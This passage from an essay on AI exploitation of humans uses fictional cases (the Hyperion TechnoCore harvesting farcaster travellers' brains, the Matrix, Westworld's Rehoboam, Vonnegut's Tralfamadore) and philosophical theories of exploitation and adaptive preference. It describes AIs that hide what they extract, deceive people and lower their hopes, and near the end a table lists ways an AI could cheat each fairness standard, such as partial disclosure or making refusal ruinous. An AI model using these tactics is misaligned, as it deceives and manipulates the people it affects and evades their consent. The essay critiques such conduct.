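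An AI could leave people better off than they would be without it and still exploit them. Investigators would also have to work out what fair terms would have been, which is difficult. Suppose an hour of someone's brain time is worth $10 to an AI, and the person would accept any payment above $2. If the AI provides benefits worth $3, it gets $7 of the $8 total gain. That looks unfair. An equal split would give the person $6, but equal splits can't be the general rule. If a hiker dying of thirst values her life at a million dollars and buys water for $1,000, she gets about 99.9% of the gains, and nobody thinks she is exploiting the seller.

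Wertheimer's own standard is the price in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. For brain time, this price would depend on how many AIs were buying. If many AIs competed for a few brains, it would approach $10 an hour. If one group of AIs faced a hundred billion people all willing to sell, it would fall towards $2. The Core could then have paid its travellers almost nothing and still met the standard.

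Other theorists would look at how people came to need the deal. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that lets one side gain more and the other less. Elements of the Core planned the loss of Earth and the exodus that followed, so on Steiner's account the Core may have profited from a need it helped create. John Roemer asks whether a group would do better if it left the arrangement with its fair share of property. If Hegemony citizens left without the farcasters, they would be stranded. If they could take the technology with them, they would be much better off and the Core would lose its computing. Whether they count as exploited under Roemer's test depends on whether they have a right to a share of what the Core invented, which is disputed.

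On Benjamin Ferguson's account, people exploit others only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other side. A fungus that takes over an ant would therefore not be exploiting it, even though it feeds on the ant and controls its behavior. An AI that went to great lengths to hide what it took from people would find it harder to claim it didn't know it was wronging them.

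### When nobody asked

The best defence of a helpful exploiter is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. It holds that making a deal can't be morally worse than doing nothing if both sides freely accept the deal, it harms nobody else, and the exploiter had a right not to make it. For example, we wouldn't usually blame a trader for staying away from a disaster area, and a trader who goes there and sells generators at very high prices helps more people. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it is hard to refute.

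This defence applies only to deals that both sides accept, so it does not cover hidden extraction. The hiker hears the price and can refuse it, but farcaster travellers never learned that anything was being taken from them.

The Core might answer that travellers would have agreed if asked. Doctors treat unconscious patients on that assumption, but only because the patients can't answer and waiting could kill them. The Core could have asked travellers at any portal. If it was confident that they would say yes, it had little reason not to ask.

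The people in the pods are a harder case because the machines grew them for the farm. Without it they would never have existed, so it can't have left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Comparing their treatment with fair treatment, rather than with never existing, avoids the problem. Parents who had a child to make it work unpaid could not defend themselves by saying that the child would otherwise not have been born.

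### Learning to want less

Contentment is also weaker evidence of a good life if people have lowered their hopes to fit what they can get. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by reducing their desires to what is possible or probable. Jon Elster, who made the fox famous among philosophers, argued that such preferences are not autonomous. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls them a commonly given reason not to equate well-being with happiness.

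In *Westworld*, an AI called Rehoboam denies Caleb a better job, and he concludes that he isn't good enough for one. In a survey, he would have appeared to have modest ambitions and to have achieved most of them. It may be easier for an AI to lower people's hopes than to satisfy them, and a satisfaction questionnaire would not reveal which it had done.

People adapt to their limits all the time, often wisely. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has not deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences formed this way are fully rational, and that we can tell them from the bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. Without some test of this kind, critics could dismiss anyone's happiness as a symptom of exploitation, and an honest AI could never show that the people around it were content.

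Investigators could apply the idea by telling people how they came to have their desires and asking whether they still endorse those desires. The dancer would say yes. Caleb stops accepting his life when Dolores shows him Rehoboam's prediction. Cypher would also say yes, since he knows what the Matrix is and prefers it, although he is comparing it with a world ruined by war. A deceiver could corrupt this test too by shaping how people judge themselves, as the Analyst does when he poses as Neo's therapist.

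### Being of use

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *The Sirens of Titan* (1959) offers a more surprising defence of being used. Salo, a robot from the planet Tralfamadore, is carrying a message across the universe when a part of his spaceship breaks and strands him on Titan, a moon of Saturn. Tralfamadore, a civilisation of machines, steers human history for thousands of years so that people will make a replacement and bring it to him. Stonehenge, the Great Wall of China and other structures are messages to him about its progress. Weddington, in a paper on the novel, describes the aliens' influence on all human events as "emotionally un-invested". They want a small piece of metal and neither love nor hate the people who supply it.

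The part arrives as the good-luck charm of a boy called Chrono, who picked it up in a flamethrower factory on Mars, according to EBSCO. His mother, Beatrice, suffers badly in the events that bring it to Titan. She had wanted to remain chaste, but Chrono's father, Malachi Constant, rapes her aboard the spaceship taking them to Mars. She also loses an eye and several teeth. In the end she loves both Constant and her son.

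Beatrice spends her old age on Titan writing a book against the idea that human life existed to get Salo moving again. SuperSummary quotes a remark from these years that the worst fate would be "to not be used for anything by anybody". In the novel, Beatrice says this and then thanks Constant for using her, even though she had not wanted to be used by anyone.

Most people want to be needed, and retirement can be painful for those who feel they no longer are. People who learned that an AI had been using their brains to cure diseases might be proud of it. If the AI had a good purpose, its victims might even feel worse about a life in which it had left them alone.

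Beatrice's gratitude does little to defend Tralfamadore, though, because she thanks a man she has come to love, not the machines. She has also had decades with little company to make peace with what happened, so her gratitude may itself be an adaptive preference. The events that carry the charm to Titan include a doomed Martian invasion of Earth that kills well over 100,000 soldiers, none of whom lived to find comfort in having been useful. People can also be useful without being deceived. Nurses and firefighters, for example, know whom they serve and can resign.

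### What each view would require of an AI

The views lead to different demands, and a clever exploiter might appear to meet any one of them.

| What matters most | What the AI would have to do | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Keep people's lives pleasant | It would not need to, since it could exploit them openly by this standard |
| Contact with reality | Disclose what it is and what it does | Admit to something minor and hide the rest |
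| Control over one's own life | Give people the power to stop it | Make stopping ruinous |
| Fair terms | Get people's consent and give them a fair share | Understate what their contribution is worth |
| Wants that people would endorse | Let them try life without it before they agree | Make that life harsh |
| Being of use | Tell them what they are useful for | Invent a noble purpose |

Except on the hedonist's view, disclosure has to come first, because people can't consent to something, bargain over it or stop it if they don't know it is happening. But disclosure alone would have changed little in the Hegemony. If the Core had announced that it was using travellers' brains, most travellers would still have needed the portals to get home. Their consent would not have meant much unless they had another way to travel.

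An AI should ask for people's consent before they come to depend on it, because many people prefer whatever life they already have. It should also ask each new generation. A majority could not consent for everyone, so if 60% of travellers were happy to lend their brains, the other 40% would still need a portal that didn't use theirs.

An honest Core could have put a sign on every farcaster listing how much brain time each trip took, what the Core would use it for and what the traveller would get in return. It could also have built a second portal beside each farcaster for people who preferred to pay with money.
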